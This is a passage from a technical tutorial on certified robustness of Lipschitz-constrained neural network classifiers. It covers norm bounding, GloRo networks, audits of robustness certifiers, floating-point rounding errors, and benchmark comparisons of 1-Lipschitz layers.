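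2. **Fold the layers.** Merge batch normalization into the linear layers where possible, and replace forward-pass normalization with the matrices it produces. Compare the scores before and after on some test images.
3. **Bound each layer.** Use a full decomposition with an error allowance for dense layers and the Fourier method for convolutions, on an enlarged image if the padding is zero. Multiply the bounds, using 1 plus the product for residual branches, and include the activations, pooling and preprocessing.
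4. **Rescale if needed.** If a layer's bound B exceeds its limit λ, multiply its weights by λ/B. This is necessary only if the certifier assumes that each layer meets its limit instead of using B itself.
5. **Bound the layers again.** Load the saved file and repeat the calculation on the weights it contains. This catches export mistakes and any increase in a norm from rounding the rescaled weights.
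6. **Measure accuracy again.** Rescaling a layer without adjusting the biases can change predictions, and even a harmless change of scale alters the margins. Compute the accuracy, the margins and the certified radii from the same saved file.

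## Which certificates are valid and how invalid ones arise

The validity of a certificate depends mostly on what the developer computes after training. The table lists what each training approach guarantees about the layers, what the developer still has to compute, and the norm in which the certificate holds. The last column shows whether certificates are still valid if the certifier skips this computation and assumes that every layer meets its intended limit.

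| Approach | Proven during training | To compute afterwards | Norm | Valid if skipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval or spectral norm penalty | Nothing | Upper bound on every layer | l2 | No |
| Rescaling with power iteration | Nothing, though norms stay near the limit | Upper bound on every layer | l2 | No |
| Forward-pass normalization with power iteration | Nothing, though norms stay near 1 | Upper bound on the normalized matrices | l2 | No |
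| Lipschitz bound inside the loss | Nothing | Upper bound on every layer | Usually l2 | No |
| Clipping dense layers with a full decomposition | Norm within the limit, apart from rounding | Upper bound on the saved weights | l2 | Yes, with a rounding allowance |
| Björck iteration from a proven starting norm | Norm at most 1, apart from rounding | Upper bound on the exported matrices | l2 | Yes, with a rounding allowance |
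| Muon with weight decay | Norm at most m/λ, where m covers any overshoot | Bounds for convolutions and for layers that AdamW trains | l2 | Only for the matrices that Muon updates |
| Projecting or rescaling rows or columns | Norm within the limit, apart from rounding | Row or column sums of the saved weights | l∞ for rows, l1 for columns | Yes, with a rounding allowance |
| l∞-distance neurons | Constant of 1 for every layer | Bounds for any ordinary layers added on top | l∞ | Yes |

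In every row, the developer also has to account for activations, normalization layers and preprocessing.

A penalty doesn't guarantee any bound on the layer norms during training, but the certificates are valid if the developer proves upper bounds afterwards. Projection with an underestimated norm can produce invalid certificates, even if it keeps the norms much closer to their target. Suppose a penalized network has ten layers, each with a proven upper bound of 1.2 on its norm. The product of these bounds is 6.2, so a margin of 1 gives a small but valid l2 radius of 0.11. Now suppose a projected network has ten layers with norms of 1.0055, but the certifier assumes they are 1. For the same margin, it reports a radius of 0.71, although the actual norms only justify 0.67.

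### How small errors multiply

The claimed radius of 0.71 is 1/√2, the l2 radius for a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz bound of 1. The next table shows how much of that radius remains when every layer's norm is slightly above 1. Dividing the example matrix by a power-iteration estimate left a norm of 1.0055, and the balance point in the Parseval example was 1.137.

| Actual norm of each layer | Product, 10 layers | Valid radius | Product, 50 layers | Valid radius |
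|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.010 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 1.0055 | 1.056 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 0.54 |
| 1.137 | 3.61 | 0.20 | 614 | 0.001 |

The claimed radius is too large by a factor equal to the product of the layer norms, so ten layers with norm 1.0055 overstate it by about 5.6%. To keep the overstatement below 1% in a 50-layer network, every norm would have to be within 0.02% of 1.

An overstated radius is unproven and may also be false. Suppose each of the ten layers multiplies its input by 1.137, with ReLUs in between. The input (2, 1.723) has scores of about 7.22 and 6.22, a margin of 1. The decision boundary, the line where the two coordinates are equal, is only 0.20 away, so the claimed radius of 0.71 is false. In real networks, the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely align this well, but layers trained with Parseval penalties or orthonormalization come close because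 they stretch every direction by about the same factor.

### Putting the Lipschitz bound into the loss

Some methods choose a target radius ε instead of a target for the norms, and make the training loss depend on whether the network can certify that radius.

In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues compute the Lipschitz bound L during training and lower the correct class's score by √2·L·ε relative to the others before applying the cross-entropy loss. The correct class then still has the highest score only if the certified radius is greater than ε. Brau and colleagues describe the loss as a smooth version of the hinge loss, which is zero when an input's margin meets the target and otherwise equals the shortfall.

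The example matrix gives scores of 3 and 9 at the input (1, 1). If the second class is correct, the loss without a handicap is 0.0025. For ε = 0.5, the handicap is 4.74, which leaves the second class ahead by 1.26 but raises the loss to 0.25. For ε = 0.7, the handicap is 6.64, which puts the second class behind by 0.64 and raises the loss to 1.06. Training therefore keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on this input, although the network already classifies it correctly by a wide margin.

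This kind of training needs no projection because the scale of the weights does not affect the radius. If the last layer's weights and biases become ten times as large, the shortfall of an input that misses the target also grows tenfold, and the loss rises. Shrinking all the scores towards zero would reduce the loss only to that of a random guess. To do better, the network has to increase its margin relative to L, which increases the certified radius. For inputs that meet the target, larger scores do reduce the loss, so the norms may grow during training, but this is harmless as long as the certifier uses a proven bound on them.

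A fixed limit on the norms prevents training from setting the network's scale in this way. Brau and colleagues describe Prach and Lampert's version of the loss for such networks, which divides the scores by an adjustable temperature. Higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### GloRo networks and the pairwise bound

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra output class for inputs that the network cannot certify. They call the result a GloRo Net. If the original network predicts class j, the score of the extra class is

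y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε),

where Kᵢ is a Lipschitz bound for the score of class i. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the predicted score falls as fast as it can while a rival's score rises as fast as it can. If y⊥ is below yⱼ, no rival can overtake within a distance of ε, and the network returns its prediction. Otherwise it abstains.

Two scores usually cannot both change at their maximum rates in opposite directions. Leino and colleagues therefore also give a tighter version, which replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a bound Lᵢⱼ on how fast the difference between the two scores can change. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute this pairwise bound for a network with n weight matrices as

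Lᵢⱼ = ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖₂,

where wᵢ is the row for class i in the last matrix. Dividing the margin by this bound gives Tsuzuku and colleagues' second l2 formula, which is exact for a single layer.

For the example matrix, K₁ is 3 and K₂ is 6.40, while the pairwise bound is √26 ≈ 5.10. With ε = 1 and the input (1, 1), the first version gives the extra class a score of 12.4. This is above the predicted class's score of 9, so the network abstains. The pairwise version gives the extra class a score of 8.1, so the network can certify its prediction.

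For training, Leino and colleagues treat the extra class as one that is never correct and apply ordinary cross-entropy. The loss is low only if the network predicts the right class and certifies it. They got better results by combining the original network's ordinary loss with a term that measures how much the extra class changes the predicted probabilities.

The term "globally robust" describes the whole network. If the abstention rule uses ε/2, any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same prediction unless the network abstains on at least one of them, because their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both inputs and would have to share both predictions.

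The method uses one global Lipschitz bound for all inputs. A local bound covers only the neighbourhood of one input and can be much smaller, but the certifier must recompute it for every input. Leino and colleagues prove that global bounds are no worse in principle. If local bounds can certify some finite set of inputs, another function makes the same predictions on those inputs and has a global Lipschitz constant that certifies them all. They caution that training may not find such a function and that the product bound may be too loose to certify it. They found the product bound loose in l∞, and their experiments use only l2.

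During training, Leino and colleagues estimate the norms with a few rounds of power iteration. They note that these estimates do not have to be upper bounds, as long as the developer computes a true upper bound afterwards. That is correct, but they compute the final norms by running power iteration until it converges, which still does not prove an upper bound.

### An audit of the GloRo certifier

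Tobler and colleagues tested the program that Leino and colleagues published with their method. They trained an MNIST classifier to an accuracy of 98.45% without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which barely changes the true Lipschitz constants. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images that it had certified, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images can have been robust.

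The error came from a safeguard against division by zero. Power iteration rescales its vector in every round to keep the numbers from becoming too large or too small, and the program did this by dividing the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. The added 10⁻⁹ makes almost no difference for ordinary weights. But if a layer's weights are tiny, the vector's length can be well below 10⁻⁹, and the division leaves the vector too short. The error builds up over the rounds, and the program returns too small a norm. For a layer with the single weight 0.00001, it returned 0.0000094.

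Tobler and colleagues found two other causes of false certificates:

- **Tied scores.** To find the strongest rival, the program excludes every class whose score equals the top score. If all the scores are equal, it finds no rival and certifies the prediction at any radius. With the example matrix, this would happen at the input (5, −1), where both scores are 15 and the distance to the boundary is zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with tied scores for three image classifiers.
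- **Underflow.** For weights around 10⁻³⁸, the program's arithmetic rounded the Lipschitz bounds to zero, so it certified every input at every radius.

The figure of 98.42% comes from a network that the auditors had altered to trigger the error, so it does not refute the results that Leino and colleagues published for their own networks, which included a certified accuracy of 63% at the same radius. The audit matters most to anyone who runs a certifier on a network downloaded from a stranger, because whoever supplies the weights can exploit such errors. Tobler and colleagues consider the program good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for the final certificates.

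### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks whether each part of a program meets its specification. The specification for their certification routine requires that whenever the routine accepts a vector of scores at radius ε, the prediction is robust at that radius for every input that produces those scores. The proof covers the code as well as the mathematics behind it. It assumes a few standard facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm.

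Once per network, the program uses Gram iteration to compute an upper bound on each layer's norm and combines these layer bounds into a bound Lᵢⱼ for each pair of classes i and j. For each input, it checks that the predicted class's score exceeds every other score by more than Lᵢⱼ · ε. Tied scores fail this test even at ε = 0.

The program stores numbers as exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Repeated matrix multiplication would soon give these fractions enormous numerators and denominators, so in every round the program cuts the entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It also needs square roots that are never too small, so it computes them with Heron's method, which starts above √x and repeatedly replaces r with (r + x/r)/2, a value that is never below √x.

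Tobler and colleagues applied the certifier to three networks they had trained with the GloRo method. Fashion MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | l2 radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy, GloRo program | Certified accuracy, verified program | Time to bound the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.41 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
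| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.57 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 36.17 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

Replacing the estimates with proven bounds lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.22 points. The bounds were also tight enough to be useful. On MNIST, the program certified 95.74% of the test images as robust, counting both correct and incorrect predictions, compared with an upper limit of 97.46% found using several standard attacks.

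Computing the norms for CIFAR-10 takes 19 hours because the certifier uses exact arithmetic on a first layer with 3,072 inputs. Once the norms are known, checking an input takes about 8 milliseconds regardless of the network's size. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but actual networks round after almost every operation.

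### Counterexamples from floating-point rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asks whether this rounding can make the verified certifier wrong. Rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as a computer runs it has no Lipschitz constant. Although the product bound is usually too high, its slack may not absorb these small errors, and increasing L cannot solve the problem in general.

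Murray first searched for any counterexample, using the three networks from Tobler and colleagues' tests. The search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary, and then narrowed to pairs of inputs on either side of it. For each network, it found 30 pairs in which the certifier accepted one input but the network, running in single precision, classified the other differently. The certified radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision (16 bits), they were between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

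Murray then searched for counterexamples that would matter in practice, using the radii in the table above and ordinary 8-bit images, and found none for the three networks as trained. Rounding errors in these networks are very small, and most images pass the test by a comfortable margin. However, the search was not exhaustive, and the certifier never checks the size of the rounding errors.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a large constant to the outputs of the last hidden layer and adjusted the final biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this has almost no effect on the scores, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz bounds. But in single precision, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding and then subtracting such a constant destroys most of the detail in a small signal. The altered MNIST network still had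 an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found adversarial images for 24 of them. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz bound for exact arithmetic and accounts for rounding separately. The certifier accepts an input x at radius ε only if, for every rival class i,

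margin − Lᵢⱼ · ε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

The margin here is the one the network computes in floating point. E_x bounds its rounding error at x, and E_ball bounds the rounding error at any input within ε of x. The proof needs both because the Lipschitz bound applies only to exact margins. E_x relates the computed margin at x to the exact margin there, the Lipschitz bound relates that exact margin to the one at a nearby input, and E_ball relates the exact margin at the nearby input to the computed one.

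The program bounds the rounding errors one layer at a time. A layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds a new error that grows with the size of its input and the number of products it sums. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. The program also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

For the example matrix at (1, 1), the two error terms together reduce the margin of 6 by only about 0.000006, and the pairwise radius of 1.177 shrinks by about a millionth. In deeper networks, the worst-case errors multiply through the layers. Murray therefore also offers a version that runs the network in double precision for each input and measures the actual error at the last hidden layer and the size of the activations. This version takes more time, so it is intended for testing a network before deployment.

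The table gives the certified accuracy of six networks in single precision. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 numeric features, and EMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits.

| Dataset | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
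| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The allowance lowers certified accuracy by less than 4 points on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half of the certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 inputs are longer relative to the radius. A typical one is 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Longer inputs lead to larger rounding errors, and a smaller radius usually goes with smaller margins. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses less than 1 point.

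Murray also calculated the norms much faster by running Gram iteration in double precision and keeping a proven bound on its rounding errors. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms took 19.5 seconds, and the results agreed with the exact-fraction method to within 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Checking an input took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. At double precision, allowing for rounding errors did not reduce certified accuracy on any of the networks.

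The new certifier rejected every counterexample from the earlier searches, and it certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with altered biases. Murray checked the theorems with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier is unverified Python code. Tobler and colleagues' certifier has verified code but ignores rounding in the network, so neither program both has verified code and accounts for that rounding.

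The proof also assumes standard rounding rules, which some software breaks. Murray found that the widely used machine learning library TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. An appendix extends the method to this case with slightly larger error terms. The theory does not cover operations that hardware merges or carries out in other non-standard ways.

### What reduced-precision training adds

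Developers often train large networks with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Brau and colleagues mention LipNeXt, a design that scales to a billion parameters and keeps its weight matrices orthogonal during training. LipNeXt uses reduced precision to do this with fewer computing resources. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

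An update that keeps a matrix orthogonal in exact arithmetic keeps it only approximately orthogonal on a computer. Rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 can change a weight by up to 0.4%. If the rounding errors are independent, a 1,000×1,000 orthogonal matrix typically ends up with a norm of about 1.002, and the norms of 50 such layers multiply to about 1.1. A certifier that assumes the norms are 1 by construction would overstate the radii by roughly 10%. Errors from individual training steps can also accumulate if the program never makes the matrices orthogonal again.

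The precision used in training doesn't matter if the developer bounds the norms of the final weights in a more precise format. A network trained in 16 bits can then have valid certificates when it runs in single precision, provided the certifier also accounts for rounding during that run.

A network is harder to certify when it runs in half precision itself. Each operation can have a relative error of up to 1/2,048, so the worst-case error in a sum of 3,072 products is larger than the sum of the products' absolute values. Murray's certifier therefore rejects the CIFAR-10 network in this format, and it certified no inputs for the other networks. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, which reduces the error. Murray suggests extending the method to such hardware.

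### Questions to ask about a claimed certificate

- Does the bound apply to the saved weights that make the predictions?
- Did the developer compute an upper bound on each norm, or only estimate it or assume that training had enforced it?
- Does the bound cover everything between the original input and the scores, including the last layer, batch normalization and the scaling of pixel values?
- In which norm and units is the radius?
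- Does the certifier give the right answer in simple cases? For the example matrix at (1, 1), no valid l2 radius exceeds 1.177. Tied scores should never receive a certificate. In a ReLU network without biases, halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's should leave every radius unchanged.
- Has anyone attacked the certified inputs? An accuracy under attack that is lower than the certified accuracy at the same radius proves that something is wrong.
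- Who supplied the weights? If the supplier might gain from a false certificate, extremely small weights or very large biases that cancel each other are warning signs.
- In what arithmetic will the network run, and does the certificate allow for its rounding errors? If it does not, the developer should at least show how far the certified inputs are from failing the test.

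## Accuracy, certified accuracy and training cost compared

A valid certificate can still have too small a radius to be useful, so a developer also needs to know how many inputs each method certifies and at what radius. Most published figures use the l2 norm and radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. These are small changes. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image moves each value by less than one step on the usual 8-bit scale.

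GloRo and its successors put the Lipschitz bound in the training loss. The main alternative is to build networks from 1-Lipschitz layers, whose norms stay at or below 1 for any parameter values. Nearly all the figures below come from researchers' own certifiers, few of which have verified code or account for rounding errors. Accuracies are in percent.

### GloRo and 1-Lipschitz layers in small networks

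In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) collected CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 36/255 for networks trained without extra data. Their own method, CRM, adds a term to the loss that rewards larger certified radii on inputs the network classifies correctly.

| Method | Approach | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
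|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | Bound in the loss | 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| Local bounds with MaxMin | Bound in the loss | 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | 77.4 | 60.7 |
| CRM | Bound in the loss | 6 convolutional, 2 dense layers | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| LipConvnet-15 | Orthogonal layers | 15 layers | 76.4 | 63.0 |
| SLL, small | 1-Lipschitz layers | 27 layers | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| AOL, medium | 1-Lipschitz layers | Much larger than GloRo's | 71.1 | 63.8 |

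The 1-Lipschitz networks certified 4 to 5 percentage points more images than GloRo, but they were larger. CRM then surpassed them with a network the size of GloRo's. The order changes on Tiny-ImageNet, where GloRo, with eight convolutional and two dense layers, certified 22.4% of images at the same radius, compared with 19.5% for the small SLL network and 18.0% for CRM.

On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, the same collection lists a certified accuracy of 63.4% for CRM and 50.1% for GloRo, both with four convolutional and three dense layers. Leino and colleagues published 63% for their GloRo network at that radius, so CRM's lead may not be real.

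### Tighter bounds for ordinary layers

Part of GloRo's disadvantage comes from the product bound, which assumes that every unit is active. In 2021, Huang, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a local bound that covers only a small ball around one input. They calculate the range of values that each ReLU can receive within the ball. If the range is entirely negative, the unit outputs zero throughout the ball, so they delete its row from one weight matrix and its column from the next, which never raises either matrix's spectral norm.

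Suppose a network has two layers, both with weight matrix W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]], and a ReLU between them. For the input (1, −1), the first layer outputs 3 and −1, and the second output stays negative for all inputs within a distance of 0.156. The program can therefore delete that unit when bounding the network over a ball of radius 0.15, which leaves the row (3, 0) in the first layer and the column (3, 4) in the second. This gives a local Lipschitz bound of 3 · 5 = 15, compared with a global bound of 45. The network's scores are 9 and 12, so using the local bound increases the certified radius from 0.047 to 0.141.

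The gain shrinks at larger radii, where fewer units are certain to stay off. The activation also matters. In the collection by Fazlyab and colleagues, the two CIFAR-10 versions of the local method that don't use MaxMin reached 51.3 and 54.3, both below GloRo.

CRM keeps a global bound but tightens it. It uses the identity

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The first half is linear, so the matrices on either side of it combine into one. The second half has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. For a layer A followed by a ReLU and a layer B, the bound is

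½‖BA‖ + ½‖B‖ · ‖A‖,

which never exceeds the product. For the two copies of W it is 43.1, between the product of 45 and the true constant of about 41.2.

The improvement is far larger in deep networks. In the CIFAR-10 network trained with CRM, the new bound averaged 11.3 for a pair of classes, compared with 93.5 for the old one. This comparison somewhat overstates the new bound's advantage, because the training loss included the new bound and did not directly penalize the old one.

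### Seven 1-Lipschitz layers under the same conditions

Results from separate papers mix the effects of layers, losses, network sizes and training times. In 2024, Prach, Brau and colleagues held most of these fixed in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. They trained seven kinds of convolutional layer with the same architecture, loss and optimizer, for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The networks came in four sizes, from XS (1.5 million parameters) to L (100 million). For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings and chose the one with the best certified accuracy on held-out training images.

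The table shows each layer's best certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours, with the network size in brackets. The networks used no extra images beyond ordinary crops and similar alterations.

| Layer | How it meets the limit | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Orthogonal, from an exponential series | 66.3 (M) | 21.2 (M) | Several convolutions per layer, also in prediction |
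| CPL | Residual layer scaled by its squared spectral norm | 65.2 (L) | 20.3 (M) | Two convolutions per layer |
| LOT | Orthogonal, from an inverse square root | 64.6 (S) | 21.9 (S) | Size L does not fit in 80 GB |
| SLL | Like CPL, with a computed bound | 62.8 (M) | 18.8 (L) | Two convolutions per layer |
| AOL | Rescales columns using a computed bound | 61.5 (L) | 21.0 (M) | Slower training at large sizes |
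| BCOP | Orthogonal, from the Björck–Bowie iteration | 61.5 (L) | 17.2 (M) | Slow training |
| Cayley | Orthogonal, from a matrix inverse | 61.1 (S) | 19.5 (S) | Slow training, much memory |

SOC came first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its training epochs took about three times as long as those with ordinary convolutions. CPL was only slightly slower than ordinary convolutions, and it did best on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 82.4 against 78.4 for SOC. Prach and colleagues therefore recommend CPL overall, SOC if computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP if predictions have to be fast, because after training these two need no more computation than ordinary convolutions.

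Both top recommendations rely on approximations that can invalidate a certificate. SOC cuts off its series after 12 terms during prediction, and CPL divides by a power-iteration estimate. If CPL used the estimate of 6.672 for the example matrix instead of 6.708, the layer's norm could reach 1.022. A developer who picks either layer still has to bound the approximation error.

Larger networks complete fewer passes through the data within a fixed time limit, and size M usually beat size L. The study covers only layers that meet the norm limit by construction, so it does not compare them with penalties or with a bound in the loss.

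### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The comparison by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* does include a bound in the loss. They started from LiResNet, a residual successor to GloRo, and replaced only its main convolutional layers. They trained every version with the same loss and 4 million extra CIFAR-10 images made by a generative model.

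LiResNet's own layers, trained with the bound in the loss, reached a certified accuracy of 78.1% at radius 36/255 and 54.2% at 108/255. The new orthogonal layer, BRO, reached 78.3% and 54.5%. Five other constructions scored between 76.4% and 78.2% at the smaller radius. The 0.2-point gap between BRO and LiResNet's layers at that radius is 20 test images, too few to show which is better. The networks also differed in size, from 59 million to 83 million parameters, and because of memory limits some orthogonal versions had 2 or 6 convolutional layers in the main part of the network instead of 12.

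LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is the largest network of this kind. At every step, its optimizer multiplies each orthogonal matrix by an approximate rotation instead of adding an update. For small steps, the approximation is I + A + A²/2, where Aᵀ = −A, which stretches vectors slightly. In two dimensions, 5,000 steps of the largest size for which LipNeXt uses this formula would raise the norm by about 0.1%. To correct this, the program replaces each matrix once per epoch with the nearest orthogonal one, which is a true projection in Frobenius distance.

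LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves the length of every image only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results.

| Network | Approach | Parameters | Extra images | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
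|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 1-Lipschitz layers | 136M | None | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | Bound in the loss | 83M | None | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | Orthogonal layers | 68M | None | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | Orthogonal layers | 64M | None | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | Orthogonal layers | 256M | None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet | Bound in the loss | 83M | 4M generated | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.1 |
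| BRONet | Orthogonal layers | 68M | 4M generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | Orthogonal layers | 512M | Generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

Generated images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 8.3 points, far more than any change of layer did in the controlled test. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues does not rank the layers, because the best choice depends on memory, architecture and radius. It does cite a study which found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size needs twice as many new images as the one before.

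The results below are for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at 36/255. Times are for one epoch on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | None | 45.6 | 35.0 | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86M | None | 49.3 | 37.6 | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86M | 2M generated | 52.3 | 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | None | 55.9 | 40.3 | 8.9 |
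| LipNeXt | 2B | None | 57.0 | 41.2 | 17.8 |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points over earlier work at this radius. The improvement is only 0.5 points over BRONet trained on generated images, and their network has 23 times as many parameters. The lead is larger at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 22.4%, against 14.2% for LiResNet with 51 million. Neither of these two networks was trained with extra images.

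LipNeXt processes an epoch quickly for its size because it trains in the 16-bit format bfloat16. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, so it needed 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which take more memory.

### Rescaling, fading gradients and orthogonality

Dividing the example matrix by its spectral norm changes its singular values to 1 and 1/3. AOL's rule happens to give the same result for this matrix. The layer then meets the limit of 1 but shrinks some signals to a third of their length.

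Gradients have the same problem, because backpropagation multiplies them by Wᵀ. If the weaker directions of ten such layers align, a gradient in that direction shrinks to about 0.00002 of its size, and the first layers barely learn from it. Orthogonal matrices and MaxMin activations avoid this because they preserve the length of every gradient.

BRO produces an orthogonal matrix directly from free parameters V:

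W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

With V = (3, 4), the first column of the example matrix, this gives [[0.28, −0.96], [−0.96, −0.28]], a reflection whose singular values are both 1.

Prach and colleagues found no evidence of vanishing gradients in AOL, CPL and SLL, although these layers can shrink signals and so should, in theory, train worse than orthogonal layers. CPL even beat three of the four orthogonal layers on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that these layers do not stay contractive. Hu and colleagues report that in experiments they become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. Another may be the shortcut in CPL and SLL, which carries the input past the weights. In the controlled comparison, layers with a built-in shortcut generally did best, and layers that start as the identity did better than those with neither feature. The risk of vanishing gradients is therefore a reason to avoid long stacks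 of matrices that are only rescaled, but it does not make exact orthogonality necessary.

### Uneven budgets across layers

A bound in the loss depends on the product of the norms, so one layer can have a large norm if another has a small one. Suppose two layers with a ReLU between them have norms of 4 and 0.25. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 4 and multiplying the second layer's weights by 4 gives both layers a norm of 1. The scores, the product bound of 1 and every certified radius stay the same.

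Methods that act on each layer separately treat the two versions differently. The sum of squared norms in the spectral norm regularizer is 16.06 for the uneven pair and 2 for the even one, so the regularizer pushes towards equal norms. A hard limit of 1 per layer would reduce the norm of 4 to 1 and leave the norm of 0.25 unchanged. The product would then be 0.25, and a certifier that assumed a bound of 1 would report radii four times smaller than necessary.

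The split also affects training speed. If each layer is a single weight, a gradient step changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. The same learning rate therefore changes the uneven pair's product about eight times as much as the even pair's, which could make training unstable.

In plain ReLU networks, dividing the norm budget unevenly between layers adds no new functions, because rescaling the layers can always even it out. This isn't true of residual networks. Two blocks of the form x + f(x) have a bound of 4 if both branches have norm 1, and also if one branch has norm 3 and the other is zero. Rescaling can't convert one arrangement into the other, because the shortcut always has norm 1. Training can settle on either arrangement if the loss penalizes only the total bound, but not if each branch has a fixed limit.

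Budgets can also be uneven within a layer. In the network with two copies of the example matrix, dividing the first row of the first matrix by 0.65 and multiplying the first column of the second by 0.65 leaves the scores unchanged but lowers the product bound from 45 to 41.24, almost exactly the true constant. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best factors in a three-layer MNIST network and lowered its bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method based on semidefinite programming reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes. The quick search would increase every certified radius by 22% without retraining, provided the developer then computes upper bounds on the norms of the rescaled matrices.

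A penalty on the product can make the same improvement during training. Kuang and colleagues prove this for an idealized stack of square linear layers that together compute the identity. The product of the layers' norms reaches its minimum, the true constant of 1, exactly when every layer is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. In this case, the penalty leads to the kind of layer that the other approach builds in from the start.

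### Whether a hard limit costs accuracy

The 1-Lipschitz networks above are less accurate than ordinary ones. Without extra images, the best reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10, while the unconstrained wide residual networks in Gouk and colleagues' experiments exceeded 95%. Béthune and colleagues argue in *Pay Attention to Your Loss* (2022) that the constraint itself is not the cause, because 1-Lipschitz classifiers can fit any decision boundary.

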